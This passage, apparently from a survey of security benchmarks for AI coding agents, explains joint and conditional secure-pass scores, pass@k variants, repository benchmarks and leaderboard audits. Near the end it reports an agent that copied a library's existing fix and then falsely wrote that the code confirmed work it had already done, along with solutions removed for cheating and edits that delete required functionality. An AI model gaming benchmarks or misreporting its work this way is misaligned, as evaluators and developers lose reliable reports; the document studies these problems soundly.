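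Their results show how large the distortion could be. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, produced a working application in 12.8% of tasks and a working, secure one in 3.8%. That leaves 9.0% that worked but had a proven vulnerability. If every other task counted as secure, including those without a working application, the model's security rate would be 91%. The same calculation gives 82% for the much stronger GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which produced working applications in 52.6% of tasks and working, secure ones in 34.2%. The weaker model would score higher because so few of its applications could be attacked.

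Excluding the broken applications reverses the order. Of the applications that worked, 30% of Qwen's were secure, compared with 65% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's. But Qwen's figure is based on only about 50 applications, which were the easiest for it to build.

A security rate also depends on whether it counts tests or tasks. In DualGauge, GPT-5 passed 72.7% of the individual security tests in Python but passed every security test on only 34.5% of the tasks. An attacker needs only one hole, so the lower figure is closer to what a developer wants to know, though the judge's errors also distort it more. Many of the failures came from partial protection. Patir and colleagues examined ten failures to control user input, and in nine of them the code contained a check that missed the actual attack.

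A security rate also gives the wrong incentive to anyone trying to improve a model. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) object that methods for making models write secure code can score well by deleting functionality. In an example from the *SoK* review, Patir and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B criticise and revise its own code. One task required the program to run the command `ls -l`, which lists a folder's contents, and the risk was that a user could slip in a second command. The revised program listed the folder without running any command. This removed the risk but did not meet the task's requirement, and the program failed the functional test.

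Researchers can overlook a loss of functionality if they measure security on one set of tasks and functionality on another. SafeCoder, a method that trains models on examples of secure code, was tested this way by its developers, who found that it made CodeLlama-7B's code much more secure with no loss of functionality. Peng and colleagues scored both properties on the same code and found that SafeCoder cut the share of working solutions from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. They suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations, which would not show up on a functional benchmark made up of algorithm puzzles.

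The loss can be small or absent. When Patir and colleagues tested SafeCoder on Qwen2.5-14B, the share of working solutions fell from 68.9% to 65.5% on CWEval and rose from 12.8% to 17.1% on BaxBench.

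## Scores that combine working code and secure code

A functional pass rate and a security rate are each misleading on their own, so researchers test the same code for both properties and combine the results. The joint score is the share of all runs whose code both works and is secure. The conditional score is the share of secure runs among those whose code works. With one run per task, the two scores differ only in the denominator, but they can still rank two agents in opposite orders.

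### The two formulas

Both scores first appeared with CodeGuard+, a benchmark that tests the same code for function and security. Patir and colleagues write them as variants of pass@k. As before, n is the number of runs at a task and c is the number that pass the functional tests. The new count, sp, is the number that pass both the functional tests and the security check:

`joint score: secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − sp, k) / C(n, k)`

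`conditional score: secure@pass = 1 − C(c − sp, k) / C(c, k)`

The joint score uses the pass@k formula with a stricter definition of success. The conditional score uses the same reasoning but draws only from the c working runs. For both, the benchmark score is the average over tasks.

The agent in the earlier example attempted the download endpoint 10 times and produced 3 working versions. Suppose one of the 3 also blocks path traversal, so n = 10, c = 3 and sp = 1. The joint score at k = 1 is 1/10. At k = 5, 126 of the 252 possible choices of five runs leave out the secure one, so the joint score is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50. The conditional score at k = 1 is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

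The conditional score is undefined when k is larger than the number of working runs. Here there are only three, so the score is undefined at k = 5. If an agent never solves a task, the score is undefined at every k, and the task drops out of the average.

Researchers also average the conditional score in different ways. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) pools the working runs from a group of tasks and reports the share that is insecure, called the Conditional Vulnerability Rate. Suppose an agent attempts each of two tasks 10 times. On the first task, all 10 runs work and 2 are secure. On the second, only 1 run works, and it is secure. Averaging the two tasks' scores (20% and 100%) gives a conditional score of 60%, while pooling the runs gives 3 secure runs out of 11, or 27%. Patir and colleagues made only one run per task, so their conditional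 score is the joint score divided by pass@1.

### How the ranking can flip

Suppose two agents each make one run at the same 100 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 80 | 40 |
| Working and secure | 24 | 22 |
| Working but insecure | 56 | 18 |
| Joint score | 24% | 22% |
| Conditional score | 30% | 55% |

Agent A is slightly ahead on the joint score and far behind on the conditional score. The joint score measures how likely a task is to end in code that works and is secure. The conditional score is for someone who already has code that passes its tests and wants to know how likely it is to be secure.

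The joint score penalizes broken and vulnerable programs equally, though their consequences differ in practice. Peng and colleagues point out that developers can easily spot and discard broken code but often miss vulnerabilities in working code. A developer who ships everything that passes the functional tests would ship 56 vulnerable programs from Agent A and 18 from Agent B.

The conditional score is also flawed because it compares the agents on different tasks. Suppose Agent A solved all 40 tasks that Agent B solved, and 22 of its solutions to those were secure. Both agents would then score 55% on the shared tasks. Agent A's overall score would be lower only because of the 40 extra tasks it solved, where just 2 of its solutions were secure and Agent B solved none. Comparing conditional scores only on tasks that both agents solved avoids this problem but leaves a smaller sample.

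Some papers instead report the gap between the functional score and the joint score. At k = 1, this gap is the share of all runs that work but are insecure, so it is 56 points for Agent A and 18 for Agent B. Santos de Moura and colleagues measured it for 32 models from seven families, with 100 attempts at each of CWEval's 119 short tasks. Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

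The gap between the working-code score and the joint score can stay nearly the same even when a model improves. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, wrote working code in 69% of attempts and code that was both working and secure in 38%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 94% and about 66%. The gap shrank by only about 3 points, which is not statistically significant, but the joint score rose by about 28 points, and the conditional score, the share of working code that is secure, rose from 55% to about 70%. The gap changed little because the newer model also solves many more tasks in which it can make a security mistake.

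An average can also hide poor results on individual types of vulnerability. On path traversal, the flagship models from OpenAI and DeepSeek improved strongly, but at least half of the working solutions from each of the other newest models in the study were insecure.

### What self-critique did to the scores

Patir and colleagues found that the two scores gave very different results when they had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticise and revise its own code on CWEval. The counts in the table can be calculated from the percentages because each of the 119 tasks was run once.

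| | Without self-critique | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness (pass@1) | 84.9% | 59.7% |
| Joint score | 60.5% | 57.1% |
| Conditional score | 71.3% | 95.8% |
| Working and secure | 72 | 68 |
| Working but insecure | 29 | 3 |
| Not working | 18 | 48 |

Self-critique left about as many secure, working programs as before, removed almost all the vulnerable ones, and produced 30 more programs that didn't work. The conditional score alone would therefore suggest that self-critique nearly solved the security problem, while the joint score, which had a small drop that is not statistically significant, would suggest that it did very little.

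Whether that is an improvement depends on the developer. A developer with good functional tests would notice the broken programs, ask for another attempt, and be much less likely to ship a vulnerability, but one who needs the code to work the first time would be worse off.

One of the broken programs shows why a functional test can reject a security improvement. The task was to encrypt data with AES, a standard cipher, in a mode called CBC. CBC needs an unpredictable starting value for each message, and the weakness under test, CWE-329, is the use of a predictable one. Generating the value at random would have been enough, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to GCM, a mode that also detects tampering. That could well be the better design for a new program with no existing data. But CWEval's functional test decrypts the output as CBC, so the program failed. Existing software that expects CBC would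 also be unable to decrypt the output.

The joint score counts a broken program as a failure, while the conditional score excludes it. If a model replaces a working but vulnerable program with a broken one, its conditional score therefore goes up, even though it has written no additional secure programs.

In the Codex harness, the same model reached a joint score of 91.6% and a conditional score of 94.8%. Self-critique scored one point higher than the harness on the conditional score but 34 points lower on the joint score. Naming the relevant security principles in the prompt had an effect similar to that of self-critique, but milder.

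Self-critique doesn't always break working code. On BaxBench's web applications, it slightly raised the share of Qwen2.5-14B's applications that worked, to 13.5%. It also nearly doubled the model's joint score, to 7.4%, and raised its conditional score from 30.0% to 54.7%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, however, the joint score fell from 34.2% to 30.6% while the conditional score rose from 65.0% to 79.5%, the same pattern as on CWEval.

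### Why the best of several runs flatters security

Like pass@5, the joint score at k = 5 is useful to a developer only if someone can pick out the successful run. Functional tests aren't enough, because they don't show which working runs are secure.

In the endpoint example, suppose the developer runs the agent k times, discards every version that fails the functional tests, and picks one of the rest at random. The last column gives the chance that the developer ends up with secure code.

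| k | At least one run works | At least one run works and is secure | The developer's pick works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

With more runs, the joint score climbs to 1, but the developer's chance stops rising at one third, which is the conditional score at k = 1. Repeated runs help the developer get working code, but once they have it, further runs don't help unless they can check its security. With an imperfect security check, the developer's chance would usually fall between the values in the last two columns.

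When k is above 1, the conditional score overstates security in the same way, because only one of the k working solutions has to be secure. In the example, it rises from one third at k = 1 to two thirds at k = 2.

In Peng and colleagues' results, weaker models gained the most from extra attempts. With one attempt (k = 1), Llama 3.1 8B had a joint score of 26.5% and Claude 3.5 Haiku had 43.2%. With 50 attempts (k = 50), they were almost level, at 60.3% and 60.5%. The largest Llama 3.1 model went from 7 points behind Claude 3.5 Haiku at k = 1 to 4 points ahead at k = 50. These models are old, but the choice of k can change the order of any leaderboard in this way.

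*CIPHER* (2026), a study of the security of generated cryptographic code, rejects best-of-k scoring for security. It argues that a hard-coded key remains exploitable even if the model's other attempts were clean, and that developers can't reliably tell secure attempts from insecure ones without expert review. It instead reports the share of all attempts that contain at least one vulnerability.

A high k is still useful in research. Santos de Moura and colleagues use k = 1 to represent the single answer that a developer typically accepts, and k = 50 to test whether a model can produce a secure solution at all. For three of the model families they studied (Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot), the gap between functional and joint scores widened at k = 50 in the second of three generations but did not change significantly at k = 1. They infer that these models had stopped finding any secure solution to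 some tasks, even though a single attempt was no less secure on average. This matters to anyone who plans to generate many candidates and filter them with a good security check, because the filter can only select a secure solution if the model has produced one.

### Requiring every run to be secure

The all-runs score pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, introduced for work in which consistency matters, can be adapted to security in the same way as pass@k:

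`all-k joint score = C(sp, k) / C(n, k)`

At k = 1, the all-k score equals the ordinary joint score, but the two can differ at higher k. The endpoint agent's all-k score is 0.10 at k = 1 and 0 at k = 2, because it has only one secure run. An agent for which 8 of 10 runs are secure and working scores 0.80 at k = 1 on both the all-k and best-of-k measures. At k = 5, its best-of-k score is 1.00, since any five runs must include a success, while its all-k score is 56/252, or 0.22.

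The all-k score suits a company that has an agent build five similar endpoints and ships all of them, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable endpoint. Even then, the score is only an approximation, because building five similar endpoints differs from running the same task five times, and because the score counts a broken endpoint as a failure although the company would probably notice it before release. Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what an agent can do.

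Both formulas also assume that the runs are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. If an agent saves notes about a security fault in its first run and reads them in its second, the two runs are not interchangeable.

### Different names and denominators

Papers use several names for the joint score. Peng and colleagues call it func-sec@k, and *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls it F&S@1. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) uses SecurePass@1, and reports that Gemma4-31B's score on CodeGuard+ rose from 64.68% to 77.45% when the model received information about likely weaknesses.

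Two papers can also use the same name for opposite measures. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) defines func-sec@k as the share of working programs that are vulnerable, so a lower score is better. Agent A would score 24% under Peng and colleagues' definition and 70% under this one.

The name secure@k, from *SALLM* (2023), a framework for testing the security of generated Python code, is also easy to misread. It looks like the conditional score, secure@pass, but it requires all k samples to be free of detected vulnerabilities and doesn't require any of them to work. *SOSecure* (2025), which revises code using discussions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, reports a secure@1 of up to 89.19%, but this score doesn't measure how many of the programs worked.

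| Name | Used by | What it measures | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| secure-pass@k | Patir and colleagues | at least one of k runs works and is secure | all runs |
| func-sec@k | Peng and colleagues, Santos de Moura and colleagues | at least one of k runs works and is secure | all runs |
| F&S@1 | Yu and colleagues | the run works and is secure | all runs |
| secure@pass | Patir and colleagues | at least one of k working runs is secure | working runs |
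| Conditional Vulnerability Rate | Santos de Moura and colleagues | the run is insecure | working runs |
| func-sec@k | *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* | the run is insecure | working runs |
| secure@k | *SALLM*, *SOSecure* | all k samples are secure, working or not | prompts |
| Sec@1 | Yu and colleagues | the run is secure, working or not | runs that compile |

Some security scores divide the number of secure programs by the number that compile. This denominator is stricter than all programs and looser than working programs, and it can make a method look better simply because more of its programs fail to compile. In the *MACGEN* experiments on CWEval, Yu and colleagues used SecGuide as one of their comparison methods. It raised the Sec@1 of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 49.1% to 70.0%, mostly because the number of programs that compiled fell from 110 to 80. The number of secure programs rose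 only from 54 to 56. The joint score, which divides by all 119 tasks, fell from 42.9% to 29.4%.

If a paper reports security and function separately, readers often can't work out the share of programs that are both secure and working. *Reflection-Driven Control for Trustworthy Code Agents* (Wang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) added a self-checking module to several models. With qwen3-coder-plus, the security rate rose from 83.7% to 94.9% and the pass rate fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. Depending on how much the secure programs and the working programs overlap, the share that were both could have been anywhere from 70.4% to 83.7% before the change and from 75.0% to 80.1% after it, so it may have risen or fallen.

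These ranges also assume that the rates measure what their names suggest. Wang and colleagues define both rates as shares of the programs that compile. But for GPT-3.5-turbo, they report that an average of 22.0 out of 25 programs compile and 23.4 both compile and are secure, which is impossible. The 88.0% pass rate equals 22.0 divided by 25, so it may measure only how many programs compile, not whether they work.

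## Repository benchmarks for agents and their results

Most of the security scores so far come from short, self-contained programs. To score security in a real project, researchers need tasks with a known security risk and tests for both functionality and security. Past vulnerability fixes are a good source because developers often added a test for the vulnerability when they fixed it.

### How a past fix becomes a task

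*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from fixes in Python projects. One task comes from the web framework Django, whose `verify_password()` function compares the password a user types with the stored one. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy check so that the reply takes about as long as usual. Without the dummy check, an attacker could find out which usernames exist by timing the replies.

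Zhao and colleagues create each task in six steps:

1. They pick a commit (a recorded change to a project) that fixed a known vulnerability and also changed the tests. They then go back to the version just before it, which works but is vulnerable.
2. They separate the tests. Those that arrived with the fix become the security tests, and the older tests become the functional tests.
3. An agent deletes the whole feature from the vulnerable version, including code that the fix left alone.
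4. Another agent reads the deleted code and writes a request for the missing feature in the style of an issue report. Its instructions forbid any mention of security.
5. A third agent checks whether the request justifies every line of the secure version. If it doesn't, the process returns to step 3 and deletes more code.
6. A script runs the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature has to fail, the vulnerable version has to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the fixed version has to pass both.

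About 20,000 recorded fixes yielded 200 tasks. Five software engineers then checked whether the security tests would accept secure code that differed from the original fix. They judged that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the original developers' code and that another 44.0% might reject some secure alternatives. After they revised the tests, 186 tasks remained, covering 79 CWEs. This version replaces an earlier one with 200 tasks and 77 CWEs. The reference solutions average 175 lines, and the projects around them average 236,000 lines.

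Step 6 guarantees that the human developers' original code would score 100% for function and 0% for security. A low security score on these tasks therefore doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people do. It also doesn't show how often agents write insecure code in everyday work, because every task is one where a person has already made a security mistake.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses, with one run per task. There was nothing about security in the request, but the prompt included a general reminder to follow security best practices. Each cell gives the share of solutions that worked, followed by the joint score.

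| Harness | Claude 4 Sonnet | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0% / 11.8% | 21.5% / 5.4% | 18.3% / 6.5% | 37.1% / 12.9% |
| OpenHands | 53.2% / 11.8% | 36.0% / 9.1% | 19.9% / 8.1% | 50.5% / 10.8% |
| Claude Code | 41.4% / 5.9% | 40.3% / 8.6% | 12.9% / 3.8% | 34.9% / 6.5% |

Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent wrote the most working code, but about 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Naming the exact weakness in the prompt raised its joint score only to 15.1%. Without that hint, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest joint score, 12.9%, but led by only two tasks.

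Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower joint score than Claude 4 Sonnet in every harness. But on the tasks that all four models solved, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Joint and conditional scores again rank the two models in opposite orders, though the sample is small because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks in any harness.

### SecureVibeBench and LSCBench

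SecureVibeBench, first released as SecureAgentBench, has 105 tasks from C and C++ projects. The best agent wrote correct and secure code for 25 of them (23.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 33%). According to Wu and colleagues, the benchmark replays an attack on the historical vulnerability and also runs a static scanner to look for other weaknesses. SusVibes has no such scan, so code that avoids the historical vulnerability but introduces a different one can still pass.

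LSCBench, the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* of October 2026, covers seven languages and 24 CWEs. Wu and colleagues turned each of its 150 scenarios into three tasks of different scope. In a Function task, the agent fills in one or more deleted functions. In a File task, it rewrites every file that the fix touched. In a Repository task, it rebuilds a larger part of the source code, or all of it in 68 scenarios. The median amount of missing code is 94 lines for Function tasks, 480 for File tasks and 2,480 for Repository tasks.

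Wu and colleagues started with a public collection of vulnerabilities, but found that many of its security tests only searched the source code for certain words. Vulnerable code could pass some of these tests if someone added the right comment. They rewrote the security tests to attack the running program, then pasted the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required this version to fail. They also required an agent that changes nothing to fail both sets of tests, so that empty files could not pass.

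Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and fixes that touched many files and lines when choosing from public vulnerabilities, so the tasks are harder than a random sample would be. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max is one of the six tested and helped write the tests and task descriptions. It came third, and Wu and colleagues see no sign that it had an advantage.

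### What LSCBench found

Every model attempted each of the 450 tasks once, with no mention of security in the prompt.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Scenarios secure at all three scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
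| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

The joint scores of the top four models are too close to rank. The interval around 25.1% is about 4 points either way, and the true uncertainty is larger because the three tasks from each scenario are similar. Kimi-K3 differs more clearly from the other models, as it wrote the most working code but that code was the least secure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a low joint score mainly because more of its code is broken. Its working code is about as secure as that of Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. The security scores for working code barely change on the 271 tasks that all six models solved, so differences in which tasks each model solved don't explain them.

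The last column shows how inconsistent the models are. Claude Fable 5 wrote secure code for at least one of the three versions in 57 scenarios, but for all three in only 18 of them.

The next table breaks the share of working code and the joint score down by scope.

| Model | Works: Function | Works: File | Works: Repository | Joint score: Function | Joint score: File | Joint score: Repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
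| Claude Fable 5 | 93.3% | 91.3% | 88.7% | 22.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0% | 88.7% | 84.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.7% | 90.7% | 80.7% | 22.7% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.7% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 24.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 75.3% | 61.3% | 22.7% | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 96.7% | 92.0% | 85.3% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 19.3% |

Wu and colleagues write that the joint score is flat or rising from Function to Repository for every model, but in their figures it rises for three models and falls for three. The conditional score fits their claim better because it rises for every model except DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For GPT-5.6-Sol, it goes from 21% to 36%.

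An agent filling a gap in existing code may tend to follow the structure around it, which makes the original mistake more likely, while an agent building a larger part can choose its own design. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) supports the idea that surrounding code matters. On 20 pairs of tasks in C and C++ projects, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4%. On 96 tasks that asked for a new web application next to existing ones, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure code by only 3.4%. When asked to explain their choices, agents attributed them to other code in the project in 76.5% of cases, and they recognised the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9%.

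The type of weakness made a larger difference than the choice of model. These figures pool all six models:

| Type of weakness (scenarios) | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety (24) | 77.5% | 34.3% | 44.2% |
| Path and file handling (24) | 89.4% | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| Injection (40) | 86.4% | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Deserialization (7) | 96.8% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
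| Access control (24) | 91.7% | 18.3% | 19.9% |
| Input validation and limits (16) | 85.4% | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Server-side request forgery (7) | 89.7% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Information exposure (8) | 88.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Deserialization means turning stored or transmitted data back into program objects, which is dangerous if an attacker can choose the objects. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes the server fetch an address it should not. For path traversal, the weakness in the download endpoint, 26.3% of working solutions were secure, and for SQL injection, 23.7% were. Models pass about 84% of Veracode's SQL injection tasks, but Veracode uses a scanner and its own tasks, while Wu and colleagues test code from projects where somebody had already made the mistake, by attacking it.

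Agents do best where the protection is part of writing the code carefully. In one task, a service had to run the system's `mount` command with values from users. All six models worked from the same description, which let them choose how to pass the values. Four passed them as a list of arguments, which prevents a user from adding a second command. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 put everything into one string, so a user could still add one.

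In the categories where agents scored lowest, the code usually needs to enforce a policy that the task description doesn't state. In one task, agents had to add a function to LocalAI, a program for running AI models, to fetch whatever a web or file address points to. The real fix allows only files in the models folder, and none of the six agents added this limit. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents don't think about how attackers will use the code. But the agents may also have had no way to know which folder was allowed, so these low scores probably reflect both poor security reasoning and missing information.

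The scores by language are 30.0% for C, 29.8% for Python, 27.3% for JavaScript, 19.4% for C++, 17.8% for Java, 13.9% for Go and 10.4% for PHP. Much of this variation reflects the choice of scenarios. For example, almost all the C tasks concern memory safety, and most of the tasks on request forgery and deserialization are in Java.

Extra work didn't make the code more secure. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and had the highest joint score, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many steps. In one task, Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks for a function that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, but none of the checks used a malicious one, and all four hidden attacks succeeded.

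The six models often succeeded on different tasks. At least one wrote secure, working code for 198 tasks (44.0%), and none did for the other 252. All six succeeded on only 19. A developer who ran all six would still need a security check to find a secure, working solution, as with repeated runs of one agent.

### The gap over time

The longest series of comparable results comes from the Agent Security League, a leaderboard run by Endor Labs. The company sells a security product for coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that agents need one. The League uses the 200 tasks from the earlier version of SusVibes, according to Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. Each agent attempts every task once, with a prompt that asks it to follow security best practices. The newest result is in Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, from 16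 November 2026. The September figures are from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

| Harness and model | Date of result (2026) | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
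| Cursor, Claude Fable 5 | June | 72.6% | 29.0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | by September | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | by September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

The joint score rose from 7.8% to about 37% in nine months. The share of working solutions that were secure tripled. Because agents also solved many more tasks, the share of all solutions that worked but were vulnerable barely changed, from 47.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 49.8% for Fable 5.1.

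Haynes points out that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from different companies and ran in different harnesses, have almost the same percentage of working code that is also secure. He takes this as a sign that the limit comes from the problem rather than from any one model. Two numbers, each with an interval of about 8 points either way, are weak evidence for that. He gives a good example of why functional tests miss these faults. One vulnerability in the Vyper compiler was caused by two lines being in the wrong order, and every functional test still passed.

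The drop in working code for Fable 5.2 probably comes from disqualified solutions rather than lower ability. Endor Labs removed 63 of the model's solutions because they reproduced the original fix from its training data, and a removed solution counts as a failure. Judging by Haynes's counts, the League scores 179 of the 200 tasks, so 63 is about a third of them. The removals also leave a different set of tasks, which makes the 57% in the last column hard to compare with the 43% for Fable 5.1.

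Two models ran in the same harness in both the League and LSCBench. In Claude Code, 32% of Fable 5's working solutions were secure in the League and 28% in LSCBench. For GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex, the shares were 30% and 28%. The two benchmarks' results are closer than one would expect, since only the League's prompt mentions security.

A separate test by the researcher Ilya Kabanov, published in July 2026, also found a wide gap between working and secure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Kabanov ran two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw each task was designed to test, so at least 47% of every model's answers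 worked but were vulnerable. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

The same four models had joint scores of 14.5% to 24.0% in the League, well below their scores in Kabanov's study. The two studies use different tasks, and the League deducts recalled solutions, so the gap doesn't mean that either study is wrong. For the same reasons, a higher score in one study than in the other isn't evidence of progress.

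Some League figures still in circulation are out of date. In the spring, Endor Labs reported joint scores in Cursor of 23.5% for GPT-5.5 and 22.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. After an audit in June, these became 24.0% and 18.4%. The League page from that month still ranked GPT-5.5 first, but five later results in the table are higher. Endor Labs has also lowered Fable 5.1's score from 37.4% to 36.9%, the same as Fable 5.2's.

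### Whether a harness makes code more secure

When Patir and colleagues put GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in the Codex harness, its joint score on CWEval rose from 60.5% to 91.6%, and the share of its programs that worked rose from 85% to about 97%. But in their DualGauge experiments, agent loops lowered both functional and security scores.

The tasks may explain the difference. CWEval's tasks usually include examples, so an agent can run its code, compare the result and correct mistakes. DualGauge gives the agent only a plain-language description, so it has to write its own tests, and if it misreads the task, those tests will contain the same mistake. More rounds of work can then move the code further from what the hidden tests require. Repository tasks fall in between, because the agent can check its work against existing code and tests but usually has no test for the security risk.

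In the League, every model runs in some harness, so the results can only show whether one harness is better than another. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, compared the same model in two. Claude Fable 5 wrote working code for 72.6% of tasks in Cursor and 59.8% in Claude Code, with joint scores of 29.0% and 19.0%. (Compagna says that about seven in ten working patches from Cursor were still vulnerable, but by these figures it was six in ten.)

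On 25 of the tasks, only the Cursor version produced a secure solution. On 13 of these, Claude Code also produced working code, but with the vulnerability. The opposite happened on three tasks. Compagna attributes the gap mainly to more complete protection, such as a check that covers every place the data can enter.

One of his examples is a path traversal task from LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. A file store had to keep every request inside its root folder. In both harnesses, the model resolved the path and compared whole folders, which avoids the missing-slash error. In Cursor, it also applied the check to the function that lists files. In Claude Code, its first draft also checked paths in that function, but the harness rejected the edit because the model had not yet read the file, and the model left out that check when it rewrote the code.

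The unchecked function lacks a safeguard that the fix included, but Compagna's account doesn't describe a leak, which weakens the example. The function still lists only files inside the root folder, so a request for `/etc/passwd` returns nothing.

The comparison has other limits. Endor Labs ran each harness only once per task, and the Cursor run mixed Fable 5 with and without extended reasoning. Endor Labs also removed more Claude Code solutions for cheating (38, against 29 or 30 for Cursor), which accounts for part of the gap.

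Other models don't show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 84.9% of tasks in Cursor and 62.6% in Codex, but its joint scores were nearly the same, at 24.0% and 22.4%. A harness can change both scores, but none of these comparisons shows that it reliably makes the code more secure.

### Leaked fixes and recalled patches

When a benchmark is built from public fixes, an agent may find the answer in the project's change history, on the web, or in a fixed copy of the software elsewhere on the test machine. A model may also have seen the fix in training and reproduce it from memory. Either way, the code passes the tests, but the result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a problem that nobody has solved yet.

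*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes how the League discovered the extent of this. Claude Opus 4.8 had apparently set a record, with a joint score of 24.7% in Cursor. Inspection showed that some of its solutions copied existing fixes. In one case, the agent opened an installed version of the library it was supposed to repair and copied the function character for character. It then wrote that the installed version confirmed what it had already worked out, but its earlier steps showed no such work.

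Recall from training was much more common, accounting for 137 of the 182 cases the audit confirmed. Evaluators can't observe a model remembering something, so they look for details it could not have taken from the task. These include long comments identical to those in the real fix, copied spelling mistakes, and CVE numbers that appear nowhere in the project. Software flags suspicious solutions, and a language model then judges each one.

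The League includes some tasks whose security tests require details that are almost impossible to guess, such as the exact wording of a complicated error message. Endor Labs leaves these tasks out of the score but still runs them, because an agent that passes one has probably seen the answer.

After the audit, Opus 4.8's joint score fell from 24.7% to 20.7% in Cursor and from 23.5% to 14.5% in Claude Code. Cheating accounted for only part of the change. The old scoring script had also counted failed tests without always checking which ones failed. For example, in a task from the image library Pillow, it had passed a solution that failed the only new security test. Correcting such errors raised some scores, including GPT-5.4's in Codex, by 4.5 points.

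How evaluators treat recalled solutions can decide which agent ranks first. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives scores with recalled solutions kept and with them removed. Readers can also use its percentages to calculate a third score, which excludes the tasks where a working solution was removed instead of counting them as failures.

| Treatment of recalled solutions | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
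|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 46.4% | 41.3% |
| Count as failures (the League's rule) | 32.4% | 37.4% |
| Tasks left out | 39.7% | 40.1% |

Opus 5 leads by 5 points under one rule, Fable 5.1 leads by 5 under another, and the two are level under the third. Counting recall as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task without it, and nobody knows whether that is true. Leaving out the recalled tasks avoids that assumption but scores each model on a slightly different set of tasks. A developer might prefer the first row, since a remembered fix protects a program as well as a new one, but that row would overstate how well the model handles private code it has never seen.

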